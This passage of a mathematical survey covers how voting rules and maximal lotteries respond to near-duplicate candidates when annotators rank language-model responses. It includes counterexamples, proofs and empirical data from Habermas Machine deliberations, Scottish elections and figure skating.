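| 2 | a | d | b | c |
| 2 | b | d | a | c |

Only the four annotators in the last two rows rank anything between the risotto answers, and each ranks only the chicken there. Both α and β are therefore 4/401, or about 1 per cent.

| On the ballot | First places | Eliminated first | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | a 101, b 101, c 100, d 99 | d | a beats b, 300 to 101 |
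| Without b | a 200, c 100, d 101 | c | d beats a, 201 to 200 |
| Without a | b 200, c 100, d 101 | c | d beats b, 201 to 200 |

A risotto answer wins easily when both a and b are on the ballot, but the chicken wins if either is missing. When b is removed, two of its first places go to the chicken, whereas all of them would go to a if b were an exact clone of a. Those two ballots raise the chicken from 99 first places to 101, so it overtakes the curry. Instant runoff then eliminates the curry first, and the curry's 100 ballots, which previously went to a, go to the chicken.

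We can turn the pair into exact clones by editing the four ballots. If we move the chicken below both risotto answers, a risotto answer wins, whether or not we then remove the other one. If we move the chicken above both, the chicken wins by 203 to 198, whether or not we remove one risotto answer. The two edits give opposite results, and independence of clones gives no reason to prefer either.

Ranked Pairs and Schulze have no difficulty with these 401 ballots. Both elect a, and if we remove one risotto answer, both elect the other. Delemazure defeats them with a different set of ballots, in which 13 of 2k + 26 annotators separate a from b. With k = 637, there are 1,300 annotators and α is exactly 1 per cent. The majorities are:

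| Contest | Lead in votes |
|---|---|
| a over b | 1,280 |
| b over c | 12 |
| c over a | 8 |
| a over d | 4 |
| d over b | 2 |
| c against d | tie |

Ranked Pairs accepts a over b and then b over c. It skips c over a, which would complete a cycle, and accepts the rest, so a wins. Without b, c over a no longer completes a cycle, so Ranked Pairs accepts it and the curry wins. Without a, the chicken beats b, b beats the curry, and the chicken wins. Schulze gives the same winner as Ranked Pairs in each of the three cases.

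Here the first risotto answer loses to the curry by 8 votes, and the second beats the curry by 12. The first still wins overall, because its huge lead over the second links it to the second's victory over the curry. Exact clones could not produce this pattern, since their margins against the curry would be the same. The 20-vote difference between the margins comes from just ten annotators who rank the second risotto answer above the curry and the curry above the first.

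*Split Cycle*, a clone-independent rule outside Delemazure's theorem, fails in the same way. Introduced in a 2020 paper of the same name, it discards the weakest victory in each majority cycle and elects whichever responses remain undefeated. On the ballots above, it also elects a from the full set, the curry when b is removed, and the chicken when a is removed.

### Cases in which the weak axiom holds

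With three responses, instant runoff satisfies the weak axiom for every α up to 1/3, provided that it returns a single winner. If it eliminates a member of the pair first, removing that member beforehand makes no difference. The only risk is that it eliminates the outsider, c, first. In that case, at most a third of the annotators rank c first, because c has the fewest first places. At most a third rank c between a and b, because α is at most 1/3. Everyone else ranks c last. Among those who rank c in the middle, at least half prefer the same member of the pair to c. Call this member a. The share of all annotators who prefer a to c is then at least

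1 − 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/2.

So a still defeats c after we remove b. A share of exactly one half would require a three-way tie in first places and more than one winner, which the single-winner condition excludes.

The threshold of 1/3 is exact. Suppose 66 annotators rank c, a, b; 34 rank a, c, b; 34 rank b, c, a; 33 rank a, b, c; and 33 rank b, a, c. The pair a and b has an α of 0.34. Instant runoff eliminates c, which has 66 first places against 67 for each of the others, and elects a. But if we remove either a or b, the other ties with c at 100 votes each, so c becomes a winner.

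Ranked Pairs and Schulze do better with three responses, satisfying the weak axiom for every α when they return a single winner. If there is a Condorcet winner, at least one member of the pair is a loser, and removing it leaves the Condorcet winner in place. Otherwise, if no contest is tied, the majorities form a cycle, say a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. If c wins, we can remove b, the only response that beats it. If a or b wins, we can remove a, and b then beats c. The argument doesn't depend on how close a and b are, so it works for any two responses. Delemazure therefore compares the result to independence of losers, the requirement that removing a losing response never changes the outcome.

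The argument about Condorcet winners works for any number of responses and for any rule that always elects them. It proves slightly more than the weak axiom requires. If the Condorcet winner is outside the pair, we can safely remove either member. If it is in the pair, only removing the winner itself can be unsafe, as in the example with 2k + 1 annotators.

Another extension uses the *Smith set*, the smallest non-empty set of responses in which every member beats every response outside the set. A Condorcet winner forms a Smith set on its own. Delemazure considers rules that always choose from the Smith set and whose outcome does not change when a response outside the set is removed. Ranked Pairs and Schulze meet both conditions. He shows that, with an odd number of annotators, such rules satisfy the weak axiom for any α if the Smith set has at most three members. If one of the two approximate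 clones lies outside the set, removing it does not change the outcome. If both lie inside, the set is a three-way cycle and the argument for three responses applies.

This last step also needs a single winner, although Delemazure states that restriction only for the three-response theorem. Suppose 50 annotators rank a, b, c, another 50 rank c, a, b, and one ranks b, c, a. The pair a, b has an α of 1/101, and the majorities form a cycle in which b beats c and c beats a by one vote each. Because these two margins are equal, Ranked Pairs and Schulze both return a and c as tied winners. Removing b leaves c as the only winner, and removing a makes b the only winner, so neither removal preserves the outcome.

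How often these conditions hold depends on the kind of election. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports a Condorcet winner in 86 per cent of its elections, but in only 37 per cent of those in which the candidates are cities. The guarantee does not cover instant runoff, which can fail to elect a Condorcet winner. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) found that this seldom happened in the 182 American elections it covers.

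Sampled responses could be less favourable, because a few annotators may have to rank a very large pool. Berchenko and Liu (2026) study this case in *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set Under Impartial Culture*, partly motivated by language-model training. They assume that each annotator ranks all m responses uniformly at random. As m grows while the panel stays the same size, the probability that the Smith set contains every response approaches 1. With five annotators, the probability that it has exactly three members shrinks in proportion to 1/m². Real annotators agree far more than random rankings do, so these results don't estimate the probabilities for actual panels. But they show that the Smith set may not be small when a small, divided panel ranks a long list.

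### How close the contest must be

All the counterexamples have narrow leads somewhere in the count, which is unavoidable for any rule that is independent of exact clones. Suppose that removing x changes the outcome in a way the strong axiom forbids. On each ballot that separates x from y, we move x next to y and change nothing else. This edits αn ballots, where n is the number of annotators, and makes x and y exact clones, so removing x from the edited ballots preserves the outcome. But the edited and original ballots are identical once x is removed, so the edits must have changed the outcome while x was still present.

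A forbidden change is thus possible only if editing αn ballots could change the result. The smallest number of ballots that must be edited to change the result is the *margin of victory*, one of the measures of closeness that *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) discusses. If 1,000 annotators vote and α is 0.01, removing either near-clone is safe whenever no change to ten ballots would alter the result. We can also count swaps of neighbouring responses, since moving x next to y on all the ballots takes βn of them.

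The 401 ballots have a margin of victory of one. If one annotator who ranks c, d, a, b swaps the first two, instant runoff eliminates the curry first and the chicken wins by 201 to 200. A developer can use this bound without knowing how often near-ties occur, but it offers little protection to small panels. With five annotators, a single dissenter makes αn equal to 1, and changing one ballot often changes the result.

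The failures can also occur in large electorates. If we copy each of the 401 ballots 10,000 times, α is still about 1 per cent and the same removals still change the winner, but the one-vote leads become leads of 10,000. *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (2022) examines how likely the axiom is to hold after a little random noise is added to each vote in any set of ballots, which is a less severe test than the worst case. Suppose the noise replaces one ballot in a thousand with a random ranking. In the enlarged election, this would typically shift the decisive counts by dozens of votes, far too few to reverse a lead of 10,000, so noise doesn't always remove the failure.

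The proofs show that a failure is possible at any α above zero, but not how often annotators produce ballots that cause one. That frequency depends on how often contests are close and on whether the annotators who separate a pair all shift the result in the same direction.

### Rules for four or more responses

Delemazure leaves open whether any sensible deterministic rule can be independent of approximate clones for some α or β above zero when there are at least four responses. His proof with three responses already excludes the strong axiom for rules that cover ballots of every size and follow the majority between two responses. Another rule might still satisfy the weak axiom, because his theorem for four responses covers only instant runoff, Ranked Pairs and Schulze.

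Goto (2026), in *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance*, studies a related problem for rules that award a fixed number of points for each place, such as Borda and plurality. Goto adds a clone directly above or below the original in every ranking, and a fixed share p of the annotators who hold each ranking prefer the original. Adding the clone must not change the choice among the original responses. When p is strictly between 0 and 1, some useful rules meet this condition on ballots of up to three responses, including the Borda count for p = 1/2. With four responses, only the rule that always declares a complete tie meets it. Delemazure's results change similarly between three and four responses, but Goto's clones are adjacent on every ballot, so Goto's result does not settle the question for approximate clones. Delemazure suggests randomised rules as an alternative, since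 a response's probability of winning could then change by an amount that depends on α.

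## Proofs about maximal lotteries with imperfect clones

Delemazure suggests a condition for randomised rules under which removing an approximate clone may change each probability only by an amount that depends on α or β. The condition is useful only if that amount shrinks to zero as α does. Maximal lotteries do not meet the condition in that form, and neither does any other rule that follows the majority when two responses are left. However, the margin by which the old lottery can lose on the new ballot shrinks with α.

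### Ten annotators in a thousand

Let x and x′ be two risotto answers and a the chicken, and suppose 1,000 annotators rank them as follows.

| Annotators | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | x′ | x | a |
| 195 | x | x′ | a |
| 300 | a | x′ | x |
| 195 | a | x | x′ |
| 10 | x | a | x′ |

Only the last ten annotators separate the two risotto answers, x and x′, so α = β = 0.01. Because of them, x beats the chicken by 505 votes to 495, and the chicken beats x′ by the same score. Annotators prefer x′ to x by 600 to 400.

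The majorities form a cycle with margins of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.2. In a three-way cycle, the maximal lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. The chicken therefore gets 0.2/0.22, or about 0.91, and each risotto answer gets about 0.045. If we remove x′, x wins with probability 1, so the chicken's probability falls by 0.91. If we remove x instead, the chicken wins with probability 1, which is a rise of 0.09.

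Other rules that follow the majority between two responses have the same problem. They give the chicken probability 0 when x′ is missing and 1 when x is missing. If the chicken has probability q on the full ballot, the two removals change it by q and 1 − q, and at least one of these changes is 1/2 or more. The problem remains with larger panels. For any odd number n of annotators, one annotator can rank x first, the chicken second and x′ third, while the others divide equally between ranking the chicken first and last. Then α is only 1/n, but one removal still changes the chicken's probability by at least 1/2.

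The cause is the jump in majority rule at 50 per cent. Let g(s) be the probability that a rule gives to a response when a share s of the annotators prefer it to its only rival. Brandl and colleagues describe two natural extremes. Under a maximal lottery, g jumps from 0 to 1 at s = 1/2, and under random dictatorship, g(s) = s. On the ballots above, the chicken gets g(0.495) without x′ and g(0.505) without x, so removing either x or x′ must change its probability by at least half the difference between these two values. A rule can therefore meet Delemazure's condition only if g has no jump at 1/2, so a narrow majority cannot decide the result with certainty.

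A weaker condition would require only one of the two removals to leave the probabilities almost unchanged. Maximal lotteries fail this condition too, although removing x in the example comes fairly close to meeting it, with a change of 0.09. If the first four counts in the table are changed to 255, 240, 255 and 240, the chicken's two contests keep their margins of 0.01, but x′ now beats x by only 510 to 490, a margin of 0.02. The chicken then gets probability 1/2, and either removal changes that by 1/2. In general, if x′ beats x by a margin w and the other annotators divide equally over the chicken, the chicken's probability is w/(w + 2α). This is 1/2 whenever w = 2α, however small α is.

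Ranked Pairs and Schulze satisfy the weak axiom with three responses when they return one winner, so maximal lotteries are less stable in this respect. A single-winner rule must give the chicken probability 0 or 1 on the full ballot, which matches its probability after one of the two removals. A lottery can give it a probability halfway between those after the two removals, which matches neither.

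The ballots on which the deterministic rules fail give mixed results for maximal lotteries. In the instant-runoff example, four of the 401 annotators rank another answer between the two risotto answers, two with the first risotto answer on top and two with the second. Their effects on the margins cancel, so the margin gap ε is zero. The maximal lottery gives the chicken probability 201/397, about 51 per cent, whether both risotto answers are present or only one. But on the 1,300 ballots where Ranked Pairs and Schulze fail, it gives the curry probability 98 per cent, which drops to at most 1/7 if we remove the first risotto answer.

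This sensitivity also occurs without clones. Khalaf and colleagues give an example with three language models on a leaderboard. For English prompts, model 1 beats models 2 and 3, and model 2 beats model 3. For Spanish prompts, model 3 beats model 1 and the other results are unchanged. Every margin is 0.6. If 49 per cent of the prompts are in English, the pooled lottery gives models 1 and 3 a probability of just under half each, but if 51 per cent are in English, it gives model 1 a probability of 1.

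### How much worse the lottery becomes

A maximal lottery's probabilities can change completely while its performance hardly changes. To see this, let p be a maximal lottery on a ballot that contains both x and x′. If we remove x′ and give its probability to x, no remaining response beats the new lottery by a margin of more than ε.

For a response z other than x, the transfer changes the lottery's margin against z by p(x′) · (M(x, z) − M(x′, z)), which is at least −ε · p(x′). Since p did not lose to z, the new lottery loses to z by at most ε · p(x′).

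Playing against x itself needs a separate argument. Let r be the total probability of the responses outside the pair. Let S be their contribution to the lottery's margin against x, and S′ their contribution against x′. S and S′ differ by at most ε · r, and the new lottery's margin against x is exactly S. The old lottery lost to neither wording, so

S + p(x′) · M(x′, x) ≥ 0 and S′ − p(x) · M(x′, x) ≥ 0.

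If a majority prefers x to x′ or the vote is tied, then M(x′, x) ≤ 0, and the first inequality gives S ≥ 0. If a majority prefers x′ to x, the second inequality gives S′ ≥ 0, and therefore S ≥ −ε · r.

In the example with 1,000 annotators, ε is 0.02. The transfer produces a lottery with 0.91 on the chicken and 0.09 on x, the risotto, although the maximal lottery for those two responses puts everything on x. By the standard that defines maximal lotteries, the transferred lottery is almost as good, because it loses to the maximal one by a margin of only 0.009. Annotators would prefer its response in 49.5 per cent of comparisons.

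Because ε is at most 2α, maximal lotteries satisfy a version of Delemazure's suggestion in which the probabilities may jump, but the loss in expected margin is at most 2α for any electorate. How reassuring this is depends on the prompt, because margins reflect how many annotators prefer one response to another but not how strongly they prefer it. A jump between two dinner suggestions and a jump between two opposed answers about abortion could involve the same tiny loss.

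The bound also covers larger groups. Suppose a ballot contains ten paraphrases, and ε is the largest gap between any two of them against a response outside the group. If we give the group's whole probability to any one paraphrase and remove the other nine, the resulting lottery still loses by at most ε, so the losses from the nine removals don't accumulate. The proof is the same, except that a maximal lottery among the ten paraphrases replaces the preferred wording.

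Adding a near-duplicate is different from removing one. Let p now be a maximal lottery on the ballot without x′, and suppose we add x′ with probability zero. The lottery can lose only to the new response, by at most

ε · (1 − p(x)) + p(x) · M(x′, x)

if the majority prefers x′. If the majority prefers x or is tied, the second term is unnecessary and the loss is at most ε. In the example, the lottery without x′ puts everything on x, which loses to x′ by 0.2. This loss has little to do with imperfect cloning, because annotators simply consider x′ the better text. If we transfer the probability of x to x′, the lottery again loses to nothing by more than ε. This is an approximate version of composition consistency for a pair, in which the pair keeps its total probability and the wording that the majority prefers receives it.

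Suppose x′ is a weaker clone in the sense of Khalaf and colleagues, so it does no better than x in any contest and does not beat x itself. Moving x′'s probability in a maximal lottery to x cannot reduce the lottery's expected margin against any alternative, so the resulting lottery is exactly maximal on the ballot without x′. If that ballot has only one maximal lottery, adding x′ does not change the probability of any alternative other than x, whatever the values of α and ε. Khalaf and colleagues prove a similar theorem, for any number of weaker clones, about *robust lotteries*, which maximise the worst expected margin over a set of plausible margins.

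This settles a case that independence of clones left open. In the dinner ballots, the dissenting annotator moved the clumsy paraphrase below the chicken. The paraphrase now does worse than the original against the chicken and no better against the curry, and it loses to the original by eight annotators to one. It is a weaker clone, so the maximal lottery still gives 1/3 each to the original, the chicken and the curry.

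A near-duplicate can therefore change the lottery only if it does better than the original in at least one contest. In the example with 1,000 annotators, x′ does worse than x against the chicken but beats x.

### Elections in which the probabilities are stable

The jumps also require close contests. Suppose that, before x′ joins the ballot, the chicken is a Condorcet winner that beats x by more than ε. Its margins over x and x′ differ by at most ε, so it also beats x′. It therefore remains the Condorcet winner and keeps probability 1, however small its margins over the curry and everything else.

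Now suppose that x is the Condorcet winner and beats every response outside the pair by more than ε. Then x′ also beats all of them. If a majority prefers one wording to the other, that wording is the Condorcet winner on the larger ballot and gets probability 1. If the wordings tie, the lottery may divide the probability between them in any way. The pair's total probability is still 1 in both cases.

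Since ε ≤ 2α, a margin above 2α is always enough. When 1 per cent of annotators separate the pair, any result better than 51 to 49 is enough. In the example with 1,000 annotators, the contests with the chicken were 50.5 to 49.5.

These results apply only to ballots with a Condorcet winner, which are less common when there are many responses. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations by Brandt and Seedig with 15 voters whose preferences follow a spatial model common in political science. A Condorcet winner existed in 98 per cent of elections with three candidates and 59 per cent of those with 50.

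When there is no Condorcet winner, continuity still gives some protection. Brandl and Brandt (2021), in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, rely on the fact that when a maximal lottery is unique, a small change in the share of voters who hold each ranking changes the lottery only slightly. As with the deterministic rules, we can move x′ next to x in a share α of the rankings to make the pair exact clones, which are safe to remove. If the election with exact clones has a unique maximal lottery and α is small enough, the original election must have a similar one.

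How small α must be depends on the election. Suppose 900 annotators form three groups of 300, and let a be the chicken response and b the curry response. The first group ranks x′, x, a, b, the second ranks a, b, x′, x, and the third ranks b, x′, x, a. Nine members of the third group then change their ranking to b, x, a, x′, so α is again 0.01. Without x′, the lottery gives 1/3 each to x, a and b. With x′, it gives 34.0 per cent each to x′ and a, and 32.0 per cent to b. No outside response moves by more than 1.4 percentage points, compared with 91 in the first example. The gap ε is 0.02 in both examples, but the margins between the pair and its rivals are about 1/3 in this example and only 0.01 in the first.

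Maximal lotteries are nearly always unique. Brandl and Brandt note that the elections with more than one have measure zero and are nowhere dense among all possible distributions of rankings. In their 2026 paper, they add that the lottery is unique whenever the number of voters is odd. But uniqueness doesn't ensure stability at any particular α. If 501 annotators prefer risotto to chicken and 500 prefer the reverse, the lottery is unique, yet changing a single vote reverses it. A given α is too large in elections that are close to a tie, and there are many more of these than exact ties.

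Brandl and Brandt's 2021 paper studies an urn process that approximates a maximal lottery. Each ball in the urn is labelled with a candidate. In each round, a randomly chosen voter draws two balls and relabels the losing ball with the name of the candidate she prefers. With a small probability r, a randomly drawn ball receives a random label instead. If r is small enough and the urn is large enough, the mix of labels stays close to a maximal lottery most of the time. One simulation had 900 voters, a clear Condorcet winner and an urn of 50 balls. By round 177, only 160 voters had compared any candidates. In all but three of the remaining rounds, at least 45 balls carried the Condorcet winner's name.

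Since the urn only approximates a maximal lottery, it can satisfy the usual axioms only approximately. Brandl and Brandt define an approximate version of population consistency, in which the merged group's lottery only has to be within some tolerance of the one that both groups would choose. They prove that every sufficiently good approximation of a continuous, population-consistent rule meets this condition when the rule's lottery is unique. They say that a very similar analysis covers composition consistency. These results concern an imperfect rule applied to exact clones. With near-duplicates, the rule is exact and the clones are imperfect, but continuity keeps the result close in both cases.

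### One annotator chosen at random

Random dictatorship, which selects a random annotator's first choice, fully satisfies Delemazure's condition. Removing x′ changes the first choice only on ballots that rank x′ first. If such a ballot ranks x second, x becomes its first choice. Otherwise, the annotator separates x from x′, which at most a share α of annotators do. The responses outside the pair therefore gain at most α in total probability, and none loses any.

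On the ballots of the 1,000 annotators, random dictatorship selects the chicken with probability 0.495. Removing x′ leaves this probability unchanged, and removing x raises it to 0.505. This increase equals α, so no smaller bound is possible. On the 401 ballots for which instant runoff failed, removing either risotto answer raises the chicken's probability from 99/401 to 101/401.

Using random dictatorship means giving up Condorcet consistency. Suppose 49 annotators rank chicken first and risotto second, another 49 rank curry first and risotto second, and two rank risotto first. Risotto beats each of the others by 51 votes to 49, but random dictatorship selects it only 2 per cent of the time. This can happen even with larger majorities. If ten dishes each get a tenth of the first places and everyone ranks an eleventh dish second, the eleventh beats each of the others by 90 per cent to 10,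 but random dictatorship never selects it.

Random dictatorship also spreads probability widely. Brandl and colleagues note that it randomises over all alternatives in almost all elections. In Brandt and Seedig's simulations, maximal lotteries gave positive probability to fewer than four alternatives on average, even when there were 30. Under random dictatorship, a language model would give some probability to every response that is some annotator's favourite, however much the other annotators dislike it. But random dictatorship, unlike maximal lotteries, never lets an annotator gain by misreporting her ranking.

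Pairwise shares are not enough to compute the result. Two annotators with opposite rankings produce margins of zero whatever their first choices are, so a developer needs to ask annotators for their first choices, which is difficult when the list of responses is long.

### Penalties, smoothness and duplicates

Nash learning from human feedback offers another way to avoid jumps, through its penalty for moving away from a reference distribution μ. Each player receives the expected margin minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of her lottery from μ, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The number τ sets the strength of the penalty. The game has a unique equilibrium p, in which

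p(y) is proportional to μ(y) · exp(M(y, p)/τ),

where M(y, p) is the average margin of y against a response drawn from p. Halpern and colleagues give a formula of the same form for standard training with a penalty, with the learned reward in place of the margin.

This equilibrium varies smoothly with the margins. Let p and p′ be the equilibria for two sets of margins, M and M′, that differ by at most η in any contest, with the same μ and τ. Taking logarithms of the formula for each and subtracting gives

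τ · (ln p(y) − ln p′(y)) = M(y, p) − M′(y, p′) + a constant.

We multiply both sides by p(y) − p′(y) and sum over all responses. The constant disappears because both distributions sum to 1. Let D be the sum of the absolute differences |p(y) − p′(y)|. By Pinsker's inequality, the left side is at least τ · D². On the right, most terms cancel because M(z, y) = −M(y, z), and the remaining terms total at most η · D. Therefore D ≤ η/τ, so the probability of any group of responses changes by at most η/(2τ).

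If we replace a near-duplicate's margins against the other responses with those of the original, no margin changes by more than ε. The clone's imperfection therefore changes any response's probability by at most ε/(2τ). For the 1,000 annotators, let τ be 0.1 and let μ give 1/2 to the chicken and 1/4 to each wording of the risotto. The chicken then gets 53 per cent. If we remove one wording and give its share of μ to the other, the chicken gets 47.5 per cent without x′ and 52.5 per cent without x, so its probability changes by less than six percentage points instead of 91.

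This smoothness necessarily weakens majority rule. When μ treats two responses equally and one beats the other by a margin m, the winner's probability is 1/(1 + e^(−m/τ)). With τ = 0.1, a response that 55 per cent of annotators prefer is chosen with a probability of only 73 per cent. A smaller τ brings the result closer to majority rule but makes the bound less useful. With τ = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 1, which excludes nothing.

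The effect of duplicates depends on the choice of μ. One obvious option is the uniform distribution over the sampled list. Suppose the list contains one risotto answer and one chicken answer, and annotators are evenly divided between them. Each answer gets probability 1/2. If we add an exact copy of the risotto answer, all margins are zero, so the equilibrium equals μ and each of the three texts gets 1/3. Risotto's total probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3, even though maximal lotteries are supposed to neutralise exact duplication. The result is the same for any positive penalty strength τ.

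When the margins are not zero, the probabilities depend on both the votes and the number of copies. If risotto beats chicken by a margin m and appears as k identical copies, those copies together get k · e^(m/τ) times the probability of chicken. Having k copies instead of one therefore has the same effect as adding τ · ln k to the margin. At τ = 0.1, a second copy adds about 0.07, the difference between a tie and a result of 53.5 to 46.5.

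Other ways of smoothing the result also count each copy separately. In the urn process, the occasional random label is drawn uniformly from the list, so when all margins are zero, each label has the same long-run average share, and a copy again raises risotto from 1/2 to 2/3. Robust lotteries can do this too if a developer treats every margin as uncertain by up to δ in either direction, independently of the others. With two responses, a response's probability then rises steadily from 0 to 1 as its measured margin goes from −δ to δ, which removes the jump. But with two identical risotto answers, a chicken answer and measured margins of zero, the robust lottery gives each text 1/3. The theorem about weaker clones doesn't apply, because independent errors allow the second copy to be better than the first.

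Brandl and Brandt observe that their results for the urn still hold when the random relabelling favours some candidates over others. A developer could therefore draw a dish first and then one of its wordings, so that having more wordings would not make a dish more likely to be drawn. But somebody would have to decide which texts describe the same dish.

In language-model training, the reference is usually the model's own distribution over texts. A text's reference probability then doesn't depend on how many times it appears in the sample, and listing the same string twice has no effect if the two entries split that probability. Paraphrases, however, are different strings, each with its own probability. If the candidates are all possible texts, the risotto answers' combined reference probability is the model's total probability of recommending risotto, regardless of how many of them the developer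 sampled. If the game uses only a sampled list and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, each additional paraphrase still increases the risotto answers' share of μ.

Even over all texts, this penalty does not preserve independence of clones when annotators prefer one wording. Suppose μ gives 1/2 to the chicken and 1/4 to each of two risotto answers, x and x′. Annotators are evenly divided between the dishes. They all rank x′ immediately above x, so the risotto answers are exact clones. With τ = 0.1, the chicken gets 64 per cent, x′ gets 35 per cent and x gets 1 per cent. If x′ were the only risotto answer and had reference probability 1/2, risotto would get 50 per cent instead of 36. More than half of the probability that x loses relative to μ goes to the chicken rather than to x′.

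With this reference, the result also depends on how often the model already gives each response. If the model recommends risotto 80 per cent of the time and annotators are indifferent, the equilibrium still recommends it 80 per cent of the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues raise a similar objection to the penalty in standard training, which they say pulls the result towards a pretrained model that is not necessarily aligned with anyone's preferences.

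## Human rankings: how common near-clones are and which rules withstand them

Delemazure studied how often removing a near-clone changes the result in three collections of real rankings by people: votes in Scottish local elections, judges' rankings of figure skaters, and rankings of short political statements written by a language model. All three contain near-clones. Only the third involves sampled texts, and each group ranking them has just five people.

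### Five people and four statements

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements a divided group might endorse. Adults living in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote an opinion, the system turned the opinions into several group statements, and the members ranked these by how far they agreed with each. The members then criticized the winning statement in writing, and the system produced revised statements, which they ranked again.

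Every statement that reached the members had already won a simulated election. A language model sampled 16 candidate statements from the same set of opinions. A smaller model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicted how each member would rank the 16, and Schulze's rule picked a winner. The system repeated this process for further statements. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), the members ranked four such winners, and Schulze's rule chose among them as well. Tessler and colleagues wanted a clone-independent rule so that very similar statements would not split the vote.

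Chooi and colleagues object to that reasoning on two grounds. They call independence of clones "brittle" because it covers only exact clones, and they argue that ignoring copies can be a mistake. Suppose the model writes 99 neutral statements, which the members regard as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. A clone-independent rule treats this as a contest between two options, so the insult wins if a slight majority prefers it. In their view, the insult's rarity among the samples shows that it is a fringe position and should count against it.

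Delemazure analysed 2,581 sets of rankings from this project, each with five people and four statements. Of these, 943 (36.5 per cent) contain at least one pair of exact clones, and 47.3 per cent contain a pair that is one swap away from being exact clones. Groups this small can produce exact clones by chance. With random rankings, each of the six pairs of statements has a 1/32 chance of being exact clones. In a simulation of a million such groups, 17.3 per cent had at least one such pair.

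Agreement among the members pushes the figure up further. If all five give the same ranking, three of the six pairs are exact clones whatever the statements say. Delemazure reports that many groups were unanimous or close to it. His counts also allow a comparison for all 15,486 pairs of statements:

| Members who separate the pair | α | Pairs in the data | Share | Share if rankings were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
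| None | 0 | 1,240 | 8.0% | 3.1% |
| One | 0.2 | 2,751 | 17.8% | 15.6% |
| Two | 0.4 | 3,716 | 24.0% | 31.3% |
| Three or four | 0.6 or 0.8 | 6,559 | 42.4% | 46.9% |
| All five | 1 | 1,220 | 7.9% | 3.1% |

Pairs with a single dissenter are hardly more common than expected by chance. The larger excess is at the two ends of the table, in exact clones and in pairs that everyone separates, and it is almost the same size at both. This suggests that agreement is the main cause, because groups that agree on a ranking raise both shares equally. If some groups had instead received two duplicates, which every member ranked side by side in either order, and had otherwise ranked at random, the share of exact clones would have risen nearly three times as much as the share of pairs that everyone separates. Some of the statements may still have been near-duplicates, since a group can receive similar texts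 and also agree on their order, but the clone counts are not evidence of this.

No one has measured how often the adjacent statements had the same meaning. Delemazure expects them to be similar because the model wrote all four from the same opinions, which is plausible. *habermas machine*, a summary of the study on the forum LessWrong, describes one session about compulsory voting in which the revised statements differed from the earlier winner only in minor details. That session compared four versions of the system, so even different versions can produce nearly the same text. But people may also rank two statements together for reasons unrelated to their content, such as similar length, which Tessler and colleagues found affected participants' rankings.

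### Same-party candidates and evenly matched skaters

The Scottish data cover 1,070 elections with between 3 and 14 candidates. Each election fills several seats, so a party often runs more than one candidate. Delemazure kept only the ballots that ranked every candidate, which left between 43 and 2,905 voters per election. None of these elections contains exact clones. With this many voters, at least one always ranks another candidate between any two, even two from the same party.

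Near-clones are common, however. The closest pair in an election has an α of 0.24 and a β of 0.44 on average. Nearly all the closest pairs are from the same party, including 99.4 per cent of those with α at most 0.2. (Delemazure gives the number of pairs below this threshold as both 664 and 694.) If we leave out same-party pairs, the averages for the closest remaining pair rise to 0.45 and 0.9. The average α over all pairs necessarily rises with the number of candidates, but the values for the closest pair change little when same-party pairs are included, because party colleagues stay close however many other candidates stand.

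The Scottish results give some support to the idea that people rank similar options together, since party membership is the closest these datasets come to a label for similar candidates. The support is limited because parties often tell their voters how to rank the party's candidates, while annotators get no such instructions about paraphrases. Voters who rank every candidate may also be unusual, as they were a small minority in at least some elections.

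The figure-skating data consist of 48 competitions in which seven to nine judges ranked between 14 and 30 skaters. Exact clones occur in 22 of them, or 46 per cent, and the closest pair has an average α of 0.09 and an average β of 0.135. Chance cannot explain this, since random rankings would produce exact clones in only about one competition in 9,000 even with seven judges and 14 skaters. The judges agree about who skated well, so two skaters of similar ability end up next to each other even if their routines have nothing in common. Annotators who agree about quality could likewise rank two mediocre recipes for different dishes side by side.

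Delemazure also computed the closest pairs in artificial elections with 50 voters and ten candidates. These pairs were far apart when voters ranked at random and close when voters nearly agreed. They were also close when voters and candidates had positions on a line and voters preferred the nearest candidates. With positions in two or three dimensions, the pairs were less close. Annotators who judge responses mainly on one quality, such as how cautious the advice is, could therefore produce near-clones among texts that differ in every other way.

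### Which rules keep their result

For each pair of candidates, Delemazure removed each in turn and checked whether the removal was safe, meaning that it didn't change the result in a way the axioms forbid. He tested instant runoff, Ranked Pairs, Borda and plurality, but left out Schulze's rule, which the Habermas Machine uses, because he expected it to behave much like Ranked Pairs. In the table below, near-clones are pairs with α above zero and at most 0.2. The first number is the share of pairs for which both removals are safe, as the strong axiom requires. The number in brackets is the share for which at least one removal is safe, as the weak axiom requires.

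| Rule | Deliberation, exact clones | Deliberation, near-clones | Scotland, near-clones | Skating, near-clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 1 | 0.85 (0.96) | 0.94 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Ranked Pairs | 1 | 0.83 (0.96) | 0.94 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Borda | 0.91 | 0.71 (0.93) | 0.84 (0.92) | 1 (1) |
| Plurality | 0.91 | 0.73 (0.92) | 0.84 (0.87) | 1 (1) |

These figures must be the proportion of cases in which a rule satisfies the axiom, although the caption in Delemazure's paper describes them as the proportion in which the rule breaks it. Instant runoff scores 1 on exact clones, where Tideman proved that it never fails, and Delemazure's discussion treats higher scores as better.

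In the deliberation data, a near-clone is a pair that exactly one of the five members separates. Instant runoff scores 1 on exact clones but 0.85 on near-clones, and Ranked Pairs drops from 1 to 0.83. Borda and plurality have no guarantee for exact clones but still keep their result for 91 per cent of them, so in this dataset the guarantee makes a difference for about one exact-clone pair in eleven.

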